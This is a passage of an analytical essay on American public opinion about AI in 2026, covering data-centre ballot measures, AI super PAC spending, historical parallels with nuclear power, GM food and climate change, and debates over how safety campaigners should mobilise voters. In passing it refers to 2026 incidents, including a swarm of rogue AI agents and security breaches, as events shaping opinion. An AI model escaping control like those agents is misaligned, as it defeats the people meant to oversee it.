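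It is also hard to isolate the effect of data centres in individual races. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown made data centres a central issue and defeated the Republican senator Jon Husted. CBS News (2026) reported that opponents of local data centres voted for Brown, but he also led among younger voters, independents and people who rated the economy badly. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa campaigned for a data-centre moratorium and defeated Governor Greg Abbott, but inflation also hurt Republicans there. About 2 in 10 Texas voters said in the Voter Poll that inflation had caused them severe hardship, and about three-quarters of them backed the Democrat for the Senate.

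The Republican Party's strategists did blame data centres in Ohio. An internal memo called them "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", according to Truthout. The strategists had private polling and good reason to get the diagnosis right, but party officials also benefit from blaming a defeat on something other than their candidate. The memo predicted that if data centres got the blame, "politicians across the country will take notice". If so, the issue could influence legislators even if it changed few votes.

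### Direct votes on data centres

The ballot measures are much stronger evidence of behaviour than the survey. People voted directly on data centres, so their views did not have to be inferred from their choice of candidate. The margins were often large. In Edgewater, Florida, 77% of voters approved a ban on new data centres, and in Alhambra, California, 82% did.

Some accounts exaggerate what these measures did. A Talking Points Memo article refers to an outright ban on construction "in Ohio", which sounds like a state law. Truthout reports in more detail that 11 Ohio municipalities passed bans and seven others passed other regulations. One of the 41 measures, in Kansas, was about a type of battery storage. The places that voted were also not typical, since a town is unlikely to put a data centre on the ballot unless somebody has proposed one or residents fear that somebody will. Because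 the 40 victories show how people vote once there is a local dispute, they can't tell us how the rest of the country would vote.

Local governments had also been restricting data centres before the election. Truthout reports that more than 500 jurisdictions had approved moratoriums or bans, while a tracker cited by Sunnucks lists 372 moratoriums and 43 permanent bans. Neither report explains the difference, but even the lower count shows that opposition to data centres has affected policy in hundreds of places.

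For data centres, then, opinion passes the fifth test. No such vote took place on loss of control or extinction risk.

### What the AI committees spent

The AI industry and its critics took part in the election mainly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The two main networks were Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First opposes overriding state laws and wants stronger safeguards, including transparency requirements for the companies that build the most advanced models.

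Both networks have backers in the industry. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave a combined $25 million, according to an analysis by The Intercept that HR NEWS (2026) summarises. Public First has significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, and the company gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

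| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | August 2025 | Some months later |
| Alex Bores' primary in New York, June | About $8.2 million against him | $13–15 million for him |
| General election, to 26 October | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |
| Share of that in competitive races | 31% | – |

Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Four people gave at least $75 million to the network over time, so its budget is evidence of what a few rich donors want, not of public support. Anthropic's money on the other side isn't evidence of public support either.

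The largest contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, was running for Congress. The two networks spent $21.3 million on his race by The Intercept's count, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all the year's primaries. Bores lost by about four points with 85% of the vote counted.

The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who wanted AI regulation could have chosen either man. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and the state's governor, and a committee backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million promoting him. Leading the Future had named Bores as its first target and could call his defeat a victory. Bores said that the attacks had helped to "elevate the issue of AI", and some observers thought they had won him votes, though no one can know how he would have done without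 them.

The networks spent far less after the primaries. The Intercept reports that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and attributes the cutback to public hostility to data centres and AI. The cutback is clear from official records, but the reason is less certain. Leading the Future had not run out of money, as it had $34 million in cash. Its leaders may well have decided that its help embarrassed candidates.

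However, Public First supports regulation that most voters want, and it cut back even more sharply, so fear of the public does not explain its cuts. Both networks may have preferred primaries because fewer people vote in them, so the same advertising has more effect, and because winning the main party's primary in a safe district usually means winning the seat. Interest groups also like to support candidates who are certain to win and will later vote on their bills.

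### Wins, losses and claims of victory

By the end of the election, AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The Intercept's total is lower, but it covers only the two largest networks and stops in late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, nearly half of it supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

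Public First described the results as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Stan's article gives good reason to doubt that. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. If voters had been punishing candidates for ties to the anti-regulation side, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done better. The simplest explanation is that 2026 was a terrible year for Republicans in close races.

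Counting wins would be no more informative for Leading the Future, because it spent most of its general-election money on safe seats and can claim many winners who would have won anyway. A fair test would compare candidates who received help with similar candidates of the same party who did not. The cases of Bores and Graham are too few and too unusual for that comparison. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nevertheless concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

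Large sums were not enough for a candidate like Graham to win in a bad year for her party. The results don't show that voters rejected her because of AI, or that they would have rejected a Democrat with the same views on regulation.

### How many people act on AI risk

Opposition to data centres fits Converse's account, in which political effects come from a small issue public. Truthout reports that "thousands" of Americans went to local government buildings in recent months to testify against construction. In the August survey, 65% of adults, or about 175 million people, opposed a local data centre. Even if 100,000 people had testified, they would be fewer than one in 1,000 of those opponents.

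Such a small group could still get results because it had a specific decision to influence. A town council holds a hearing on a known date, a few dozen residents can fill the room, and the council can refuse a permit for a building. People who fear losing control of AI rarely have an opportunity like that. A council in Ohio, for example, cannot stop a company in California from training a more powerful model.

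Protests about loss of control, membership of campaign groups, petitions and contacts with legislators measure action on AI risk more directly than data-centre disputes do. The time they take ranges from seconds to sign a petition to as much as a day to visit a legislator. Adding the counts together would exaggerate the number of active people, because the same person may sign, join and march. A march against an AI company may also include people who came because of jobs or copyright.

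Any count of group members or protesters will look tiny beside the polls. Quinnipiac's 73% who were concerned about human survival would be roughly 195 million adults, and a campaign group with 100,000 members would include about one in 2,000 of them. Few people join a group or attend a protest even on issues they care about, so the other 1,999 may still have real opinions. It would be fairer to compare the count with membership and protest turnout for another danger that worries a similar share of the public, such as climate change or nuclear war.

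In The Argument's survey, 2% of registered voters both thought extinction likely and listed AI as a top issue. That share of all registered voters is more than 3 million people, a rough estimate of how many might be ready to act. But naming an issue to a pollster takes little effort, so the number who would write a letter or spend a Saturday campaigning is probably much smaller.

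## How opinion formed on earlier technologies

Pollsters have followed AI closely for only a few years, too short to show whether today's opinions will last. They have followed nuclear power for half a century, and genetically modified food, climate change and nanotechnology for long enough to compare people's first reactions with what they thought later.

### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

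On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, but the accident dominated the news for a week. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on how the public might react to a serious AI accident, reports that support for building nuclear plants fell from about 60% to 45%, while opposition rose from about 30% to 45%. It concludes that such events can strongly affect public opinion.

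Later polls make the effect look smaller. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* tracks answers to a question that Harris pollsters asked repeatedly. Supporters of building more plants outnumbered opponents by 26 points before the accident and by 1 point just after it. The lead recovered to 19 points by August, disappeared twice in October and November around the release of an official report on the accident, and was 12 points in January 1980, when opposition was 7 points higher than before the accident.

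People reported a bigger change in their own views. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* describes a poll in which 42% said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power. Some of them must have remained in favour, or opposition would have grown by far more than 7 points. Asking people how the Hugging Face hack affected their view of AI could exaggerate its effect in the same way.

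Opposition had also started to grow before the accident. In October 1978, 56% of Americans told Harris they opposed a nuclear plant in their community and 35% were in favour, the reverse of earlier results. CBS News and the New York Times repeated the question shortly after the accident and found almost no change. The share calling nuclear plants "not so safe" rose by only 2 points, to 30%. Reuters' figure for fear of losing control of AI was similarly steady, so it would not be unusual if the incidents of 2026 left that fear unchanged.

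By 1980, the United States had used commercial nuclear power for more than 20 years, yet about one in three people said they were undecided when a pollster offered that option. Resources for the Future compared 12 questions that linked new plants to safety and found that opposition varied by 40 percentage points depending on how much reassurance the wording gave. Between 67% and 75% approved of halting new plants until safety questions were answered, but only 15–20% wanted to close every plant permanently.

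These results fit the third position on AI, that people lean towards caution but lack firm views on policy. They also show that this combination can persist long after a technology becomes familiar.

### Why people read the accident as they did

Gamson and Modigliani (1989), in *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power*, argued that people interpret an accident through the frames they already have. They studied decades of television news, magazines, cartoons and opinion columns, and sorted the arguments into "packages", each built around a central idea. In the 1950s and 1960s the dominant package presented nuclear power as progress. *Three Mile Island and the Ultimate Indivisibility of the Atom* describes how the "peaceful atom" calmed fears that the bomb had raised. When a reactor near Detroit partly melted down in 1966, newspapers paid little attention.

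Journalists in 1979 had other ways of interpreting nuclear power. One was runaway technology, the idea that people had built something they could not control. Another was public accountability, which presented companies and regulators as hiding the danger. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* explains that these became the main interpretations of Three Mile Island, and gives the example of a Time cover headed "Nuclear Nightmare". *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a company's attempt to cover it up, had come out less than two weeks before the accident.

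A rival explanation is that the amount of coverage matters more than its content. A researcher quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1994) said that opposition to risky technologies rises and falls with the volume of reporting. The dip in support when the official report came out in autumn 1979 fits this explanation well. We cannot use the Detroit accident to choose between the two explanations, because it received little coverage at a time when the prevailing frame was also favourable. The frame may even be why editors did not think the accident was much of a story.

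Gamson and Modigliani's argument gives some support to the first position on AI, that early messages can shape opinion. If people already think of AI as a technology that could escape control, they will probably interpret a swarm of rogue agents that way. But campaigners tend to overlook that the progress package still lost ground, even though it came first and had little competition for about 20 years.

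The nuclear industry also behaved differently from AI developers. During the accident, the plant's owner gave reassurances that it then had to withdraw, which deepened distrust. Amodei responded to the breaches of 2026 by promising to slow down. A company that warns about its own product is harder to accuse of a cover-up, although people may suspect that the warning is meant to advertise the product's power.

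### Whether Chernobyl settled the matter

The April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was far worse than the accident at Three Mile Island. Rosa wrote in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (2001) that Americans had been ambivalent about nuclear power since 1979, and that Chernobyl "crystallized" their opposition, which had hardly changed since. In March 1999, 60% opposed building more plants, 26% were in favour and 14% were undecided.

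Yet IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports Rosa's view that Chernobyl had little effect on public opinion. By that account, opposition had grown strongly in the early 1980s, and much of the change tracked the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe. Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* also describes only a slight drop in support after Chernobyl and a recovery by the autumn, though Bisconti works for the nuclear industry.

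The word "crystallized" looks too strong in any case. An Associated Press poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* (1999) found that 45% supported using nuclear energy, down from 55% in 1989, three years after Chernobyl. The two polls need not conflict, since people can accept existing plants while opposing new ones, but they don't show that the public had firmly rejected the technology.

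Opinion on nuclear energy has since become much more favourable. Gallup (2019) found Americans split 49% to 49%, with 65% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats in favour. Bisconti Research's *Public Opinion 2026* (2026) found 77% in favour and 23% opposed. Bisconti's industry connection and the lack of a middle answer may have raised the 77%, but support has probably risen, since Gallup's figure had reached 61% by 2025.

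Only 35% of people in the Bisconti survey felt strongly either way, so about two-thirds had a mild opinion. Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Cognition*, a review by a pro-nuclear think tank, concludes that nuclear energy has low salience for Americans and that their answers mostly reflect party and cultural identity. Although these opinions evidently aren't settled, most people do have one. In Gallup's *Nuclear Power Plant Fears*, the share with no view on having a plant nearby fell from 13% in 1976 to 4% in 1986.

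Of the four cases, this one fits least well with the view that Americans have permanently turned against AI, because an opposing majority that had lasted for many years eventually disappeared. The change took decades, however, and AI developers released several generations of models between Gallup's 2019 poll and Bisconti's.

### The same accident in different countries

Chernobyl also lets us compare countries that received much the same news at the same time. *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (Koopmans and Duyvendak) found that anti-nuclear protest surged in West Germany, grew more modestly in Switzerland and hardly changed in France or the Netherlands. Differences in radiation do not explain the pattern well. On the German side of one bridge over the Rhine, farmers left lettuces in the ground because of the fallout, while on the French side the authorities declared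 very similar lettuces harmless.

The German anti-nuclear movement already had a target when the Chernobyl reactor exploded, as 80,000 people had demonstrated against a reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria less than a month earlier. In the Netherlands, the government quickly postponed its decision on new reactors, and only a few dozen people came to the rallies that followed.

The table gives Koopmans and Duyvendak's figures for seven countries. Opinion is the share of people who found the risks of nuclear energy unacceptable minus the share who found it worthwhile, so a positive number means more people were against it than for it. The last column shows nuclear power's share of electricity in 1988 as a proportion of the share that governments had planned in 1974.

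| Country | Opinion in 1978 | Opinion in 1987 | Share of the 1974 plan achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | +12 | +6 | 132% |
| France | +2 | −3 | 103% |
| West Germany | +11 | +19 | 72% |
| United Kingdom | −32 | +1 | 44% |
| Netherlands | +26 | +27 | 11% |
| Italy | −24 | +46 | 0% |
| Denmark | −3 | +49 | 0% |

In 1978, the French were slightly against nuclear energy and the Italians were clearly for it, yet France built its reactors and Italy ended up with none. Koopmans and Duyvendak infer that people came to see reactors as less of a problem where they saw no chance of stopping them, and became more opposed where construction stalled.

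Two surveys nine years apart can't establish this order of events. In some countries, opinion may have changed first and then stopped construction. Italy, for example, abandoned nuclear power after its voters turned against it in a referendum in late 1987. The table is evidence against the simpler idea that early opinion decides policy. It also suggests that believing AI is unstoppable could make people worry less without making them think it is safe. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a national government could decide how many reactors to build, whereas people can use an AI model that a company trained abroad.

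### What first impressions did to opinions of nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. In the 2000s, researchers studied public opinion on it before most people had heard of it. *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues) found that Americans who knew little about the technology still readily judged whether its risks would outweigh its benefits. They were making up answers on the spot, much as Converse would have expected.

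People who said they knew more about nanotechnology also viewed it more favourably, so supporters of the "familiarity hypothesis" expected approval to grow as the public learned more. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), an experiment that Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project ran with 1,850 people. One group read a balanced account of the technology's risks and benefits, and a control group received no information about either. The researchers also measured people's values on two scales, one from favouring social hierarchy to favouring equality and the other from individualism to putting the community first.

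Without the information, people at opposite ends of both scales had much the same opinion. Kahan's team estimated that about 61% of each group thought the benefits would outweigh the risks. Reading the same balanced account pushed the groups apart. Among those who read it, the estimate was 86% for individualists who favoured hierarchy and 23% for community-minded egalitarians. These estimates come from a statistical model and describe people with clear leanings, so most respondents probably moved less.

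The experiment also undermined the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that people approve of a technology more as they learn about it. People with individualist and hierarchical values were more likely both to have read about nanotechnology and to approve of it, which can explain why knowledge and approval were correlated. Heavy users of AI may likewise worry less because of the kind of people who choose to use it, rather than because using it reduces worry.

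In *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions About Emergent Technologies*, Druckman and Bolsen (2011) surveyed Illinois voters in two rounds, the first on election day in 2008. They asked about carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon, and genetically modified food. Voters read different combinations of arguments for and against each technology. For nanotubes, the favourable argument was about energy and the unfavourable one was about health. Some arguments cited a scientific study and others made the same point without one, but citing a study made little difference to how persuasive an argument was.

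About ten days later, some of the voters evaluated new facts about the technology. Those who had formed a favourable opinion in the first round thought favourable facts were stronger than unfavourable ones, and tended to read neutral information as support. Voters with an unfavourable opinion showed the opposite bias. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. The voters had been randomly assigned the arguments they read first, so how they interpreted later evidence depended partly on chance.

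This is the best experimental evidence for the first position on AI, since a campaign that reaches people first could influence how they understand later information. But ten days is a short time, and no one was running a rival campaign about carbon nanotubes. It is also too late for a campaign to reach most Americans first about AI, because they have already heard a good deal about it, and many have used it and formed their own impressions.

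The two experiments don't show which values would divide people over AI either. Community-minded egalitarians saw mostly risks in nanotechnology, but O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found in 2021 that people with egalitarian values tended to support AI more.

The division in Kahan's experiment did not spread to the general public either. John Gastil, one of his co-authors, said in the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Survey Finds Emotional Reactions to Nanotechnology* that attitudes might divide as they had over nuclear power and climate change if nanotechnology got more publicity. Data from the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, showed little political or religious division over nanotechnology up to 2010. No accident made it famous and no party campaigned on it, so most people had little reason to think about it.

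### Large, shallow majorities on modified food

Americans have wanted labels on genetically modified food for as long as pollsters have asked. In an ABC News poll in 2001, 93% thought the government should require them, and a New York Times poll in 2013 had the same result. Opinion on safety is more divided. In a 2014 Pew survey, 57% thought eating modified food was generally unsafe and 37% thought it safe.

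Researchers at Rutgers University found in 2013 that 54% of Americans knew very little or nothing about genetically modified food. When the researchers asked what information was missing from food labels, only 7% mentioned genetic modification, but 73% said yes when asked directly whether labeling it should be compulsory. In an Oklahoma State University survey in early 2015, 82% supported labels on genetically modified food, and 80% supported labels on food containing DNA, which is in nearly everything people eat.

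In repeated cross-sectional surveys, a majority that lasts for 12 years would look like a formed opinion. The answers about DNA suggest that many people just approved of more information and had nothing to make them reconsider. Support for independent AI safety standards could last for years for the same reason, even though Quinnipiac's question mentioned a cost.

Europeans were also hostile to modified food. In a 2010 survey for the European Commission, about six in ten disagreed that it should be encouraged, and fewer than a quarter agreed. But European and American policies were very different. The European Union introduced compulsory labels in 1997 and approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. American regulators decided in 1992 to treat modified food much like any other, and Congress did not pass a national labelling law until 2016.

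This is probably partly because European opposition was better organised and had a recent scandal to draw on. During the outbreak of mad cow disease, the British government had assured people that beef was safe, then admitted in 1996 that the disease had probably infected humans. Environmental groups campaigned hard, and supermarkets removed genetically modified products from their shelves. Americans told pollsters they wanted labels, but mostly bought the food without checking.

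This case fits the third position on AI better than the other cases do. The main weakness of the comparison is that shoppers rarely notice modified ingredients, whereas people who use a chatbot can see what it does. If AI changes someone's job, their mild preference for regulation could become an important factor in how they vote, which modified soya oil never was.

### How climate change divided the parties

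In the late 1990s, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2001, the figures were 49% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats. By 2010, they were 29% and 70%, a gap of 41 points.

The share of Americans who told Gallup that they understood global warming very or fairly well also rose, from 53% in 1992 to 80% in 2008. Republicans and Democrats with more scientific education disagree more about climate change than those with less. Zaller's model predicts this pattern when party leaders disagree. Republican and Democratic politicians had moved further apart on the issue since the 1990s, and an organised campaign to deny the science had become well established in the United States.

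The example of climate change suggests that bipartisan support for AI regulation may not last. Parties that agree in early polls can still divide later, and informing people does not prevent this. But opinion on AI has developed differently, because the parties have already switched once on which is more worried, and Republican leaders disagree with each other about regulation.

Oil companies spent years casting doubt on the danger of climate change, while the heads of several AI companies have warned that their products could be catastrophic. The AI industry is also divided over regulation, as the super PACs show, so voters don't have a single industry position to accept or reject.

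Warning people in advance may limit such a division. *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (Bolsen and Druckman, 2015) reports experiments on carbon nanotubes and fracking with nationally representative samples. Warning people that others would try to politicise the science weakened the effect of politicisation and made information about a scientific consensus more persuasive. This approach would be harder to use for extinction risk from AI, because experts disagree about how likely it is.

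### What more than one case supports

Nuclear power and climate change both count against the claim that whoever reaches the public first decides what it will think. Public opinion on nuclear power went from enthusiasm to opposition and later to support. The parties agreed on global warming for only a few years after the issue became politically important. Druckman and Bolsen's results may still hold over a few days or weeks, but over decades, accidents, party leaders and organised campaigns had time to replace people's first impressions.

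More information did not reliably produce agreement either, in Kahan's experiment or in the polls on climate change. In both, people interpreted facts in line with their existing loyalties, so an awareness campaign on AI could increase worry among people already inclined to distrust technology companies and reduce it among others.

The European nuclear programmes and the rules on genetically modified food both show that similar opinions can lead to quite different policies. Poll answers mattered less than whether a government was about to make a decision and whether organised groups could influence it. The data-centre votes of 2026 fit this pattern.

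All of these conclusions depend on which cases researchers chose to study. Nuclear power, modified food and climate change are famous because people fought over them. Many people also objected to in vitro fertilisation in the 1970s, but the worry faded as healthy children were born, and hardly anyone remembers it as a failed technology. A list of famous disputes leaves out most such cases and makes lasting conflict look more common than it is. Nanotechnology is a partial exception, since researchers began studying it before they knew how public opinion would develop, and the conflict they expected never came.

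## Whether to inform the public first or mobilise now

Campaigners disagree about how to approach a public that worries about AI but rarely acts on that worry. Some want to reach as many people as possible before opponents define the issue. Others want to organise those who already worry, since legislators can ignore a poll majority that never contacts them. A third group would build organisations and draft laws now, then wait for a trigger event that makes AI the main story before using them. A fourth prefers to work with officials and experts, fearing a mass campaign would divide the parties or lead to bad laws.

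Many groups do several of these things at once, but money spent on television adverts can't also pay for a lobbyist or a local organiser.

### Reaching people before opponents do

One argument for reaching the public early is that what people hear first affects how they interpret later information. Voters in Druckman and Bolsen's study judged new facts about nanotubes partly by which arguments they had happened to read first. If AI is similar, someone who first hears about loss of control from a careful source will interpret the next accident differently from someone who first hears that talk of the danger is marketing. Early campaigners also face less competition, because party leaders have not yet taken opposing sides.

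The message doesn't have to be technical. Supporters of wide outreach argue that voters can reason from the disagreement among experts. If some experts think that advanced AI could kill everyone and others don't, delaying it unnecessarily would be a much smaller mistake than building it too soon. This argument doesn't depend on a forecast of how or when a system would escape control. Its weakness is that delay has downsides too, and most Americans expect AI to improve medicine.

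Continental Europe may offer more room for such a campaign than the United States. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons think AI already harms society, compared with 35% of people in continental Europe. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% gave a neutral or "don't know" answer about AI's merits. Some of those people have probably considered the question and settled on a neutral view, but the rest are the audience for an early campaign.

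### How long persuasion lasts

The main problem with early persuasion is that it fades. Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, compared records of political advertising in different American media markets with surveys of which candidates people preferred. In the 2000 presidential election, an advert lost half its effect in about four days. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, adverts lost half their effect within a day or two, and no measurable effect lasted.

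A small part of the presidential effect survived for at least six weeks. Hill and colleagues, including Zaller, attribute this to differences in how people process messages. Most people don't form a lasting conclusion when they see an advert. If a pollster calls later, they answer from whatever they still remember, so the effect disappears as they forget. A minority weigh the argument when they hear it and keep the resulting opinion even after forgetting the advert.

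About half of the advertising effect that remained on election day came from the final week of adverts, and the other half came from the previous five weeks combined. If the campaigns had advertised equally every week, each of those five weeks would have contributed, on average, only a fifth as much as the final week.

An illustrative example shows what fading does to a campaign's budget. Suppose a round of advertising increases support for limits on AI by 5 percentage points, and the increase halves every 10 weeks. After 26 weeks, the number of points left is:

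5 × 0.5^(26/10) = 0.8

Ten weeks is a generous assumption. With a half-life of four days, the increase would fall below 0.1 points in just over three weeks, apart from any small part that lasts.

Repeating the adverts in weeks 10 and 20 would leave an increase of about 5.8 points in week 26, if every round worked as well as the first. But a single round in week 26 would give 5 points for a third of the money. Early advertising therefore makes sense only if the campaign can keep repeating it, or if it leaves something more durable, such as members or a familiar way of describing the problem. If the first round reached a million people, it would change the minds of 50,000, and about 8,000 of them would still hold their new view after 26 weeks. A few hundred members of a local group might be more useful than those 8,000, because many of the members would turn up when a legislator held a hearing.

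Hill and colleagues think that persuasion can also last when the messages never stop, as with wartime propaganda or the constant arguments between parties. AI is in the news almost every day, so helping journalists report on it accurately may have a longer-lasting effect than a short advertising campaign.

These figures may exaggerate how quickly people would forget a message about AI. Hill and colleagues studied the last weeks of election campaigns, when people who think hard about politics had mostly chosen a candidate. Hill and colleagues expected the voters who could still be persuaded to be less motivated and to remember less. If opinion on AI is still open, more of the people who think hard about politics can still be persuaded, and some of them should keep their new opinion.

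### When campaigns do change minds

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones, in which canvassers talked to voters at their doors. Its best estimate is that mail, phone calls and canvassing have no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. Contact many months before the vote often appeared to work when measured immediately, but the effect faded by election day. Contact close to the election usually had no effect.

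Persuasion did work in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them. Opinion on AI should be closer to those cases while the parties lack clear, opposing positions. Campaigners therefore have a reason to hurry, because persuasion will probably get harder once each party has given its supporters a position to follow. The results also suggest that advertising will be more persuasive in a local vote on data centres than in a contest between a Democrat and a Republican.

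Kalla and Broockman's *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* describes an unusual success in a general election. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate race, an abortion-rights group used a survey to find voters who shared its position, then posted them a leaflet explaining that their senator did not. The leaflet changed votes. An AI group could do the same with Republicans who want strict regulation and whose senator voted against it. This would inform and mobilise voters at once, because the leaflet would give them a fact that connects an opinion they already hold to the vote they are about to cast. The method needs a politician with a clear record and enough voters who disagree with that record, and few races offer both.

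Kalla and Broockman also point out that campaigns can increase turnout, which favours mobilisation over persuasion. They did not test how a campaign should divide its money between the two. The Sentience Institute gives another reason for caution about awareness campaigns. Some of the research reviews it cites found that mass media campaigns changed attitudes more than behaviour, and sometimes had very little effect on either.

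### Finding the people most likely to act

The Seismic Foundation has made the most detailed attempt to identify whom to mobilise. In June 2025, it surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents were shown 15 pairs of opposite statements, designed to divide people, and placed themselves on a scale between the two statements in each pair. Seismic statistically combined related answers and sorted respondents into 20 groups with similar views. It then picked five groups that were more inclined to take civic action and either more worried about AI or more exposed to it at work. It called them Tech-Positive Urbanites, Globalist Guardians, Anxious Alarmists, Diverse Dreamers and Stressed Strivers.

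Trippenbach and colleagues recommend concentrating on two of the five groups. Tech-Positive Urbanites use AI eagerly and trust it more than most people do, but worry acutely about losing their jobs to it. They also protest much more often than the average citizen. The other group, World Guardians, is wealthier, slightly older and socially progressive. Its members vote and sign petitions, worry about climate change, and fear AI making decisions in war. Sixty percent of them think there is too little regulation of AI.

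The paper estimates that the two groups contain 20.2 million and 31.2 million people, together about a tenth of the adults in the five countries. A campaign that looked only for people who dislike AI would miss the first group.

The groups are less reliable than their names suggest. With 10,000 respondents in 20 groups, each group averages 500 people, or 100 per country, and a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 points. A different set of 15 statements would also have produced different groups. Someone who often signs climate petitions may not spend a Saturday campaigning on AI.

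Trippenbach and colleagues still have a good reason for wanting people to act. They cite research showing that when the public pays little attention to an issue, political insiders mostly decide the policy. In the United States, they expect this to benefit the technology companies. Seismic's respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, so by this reasoning their worry would have had little influence on the law.

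AI may have become more salient since then. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* covers a June 2026 survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, a London research firm that shares its name with the American super PAC network. Just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration or energy security. But concern about the next five years may not affect how people vote this year, and few American voters named AI as a top issue in The Argument's survey at about the same time.

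### From everyday harms to catastrophic ones

Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise people over jobs and children, then use the public pressure to get laws that also protect against catastrophe. For example, anger about chatbots and teenage suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability for developers. Those rules could also apply to a model that might escape human control. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single political cause, the environment.

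They admit the plan could fail. Legislators might stop at age limits and parental controls, which would calm the public without making advanced AI any safer. The industry could also organise against the campaign and describe it as a moral panic.

Even a law with stronger requirements might not help much, because testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm doesn't show whether a model would break into another company's computers. The plan works only if the people drafting the law make developers test for both, so the campaign would need experts who understand loss of control as well as many angry parents.

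### A broad movement or a quiet one

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (spring 2026) argues that people in the field have spent too long talking to each other. It reports that in March, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Most were men, nearly all were white, and some of their signs made sense only to insiders. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that talk of extinction will not get hundreds of people to a protest. He thinks jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will. In his view, those problems arise because a few investors and executives hold enormous power and answer to nobody, which is also what safety campaigners want to change.

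John Sherman, who runs the non-profit GuardRail Now, worries mainly about extinction but wants to approach the subject by "side roads" such as children's safety. He would recruit ordinary people to talk to their own communities. Research going back to the 1940s supports this part of his plan. It found that voters were influenced most by people they knew and respected locally, according to Trippenbach and colleagues. Sherman also thinks people need more persuading that they can do something about superintelligence than that it is bad. This fits the evidence from Europe's nuclear programmes, where people seemed to mind reactors less once they saw no chance of stopping them.

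The commentator Anton Leicht opposes building a popular movement. He thinks the safety community's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and he fears a badly run movement would damage both. A coalition that takes up everyone's complaints might also drop extinction risk, because the demands that attract a crowd don't necessarily make good policy. The 2026 election gives his view some support, since nearly all the local measures voters approved were about data centres and none dealt with loss of control.

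Leicht's position also fits the history of climate change and of the early state AI laws, which both parties supported while AI was obscure. A loud campaign led by one party's activists could end such agreement. But the parties had already begun to divide over AI by 2026 without any mass movement about extinction, so staying quiet may not keep them together.

McCoy replies that Congress will pass laws on AI whatever safety campaigners do, and that the groups with organised supporters will shape them. AI companies have far more money than their critics, so the critics will need voters, workers and customers on their side. Transformer adds that experts have already tried the closed-door approach, and that it isn't working. It mentions a survey from about two years earlier in which 17 prominent safety experts named insularity as one of the field's biggest mistakes.

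But publicity about how immensely powerful AI could become may also lead people to try to build it before anyone else does. According to Transformer's account, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller about the dangers of advanced AI, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Trippenbach and colleagues agree with Leicht that nobody should build a mass movement narrowly about AI safety, but they want a broader movement and he would rather not have one.

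### What protest achieves and what violence costs

Trippenbach and colleagues cite Omar Wasow's 2020 study of Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s as evidence that movements can change policy. Wasow found that counties near non-violent protests later voted slightly more Democratic, and that these protests helped put civil rights on the national agenda, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the marchers. When protesters started the violence, news coverage shifted towards crime and disorder, and Wasow estimates that this pushed some white voters to the Republicans in 1968.

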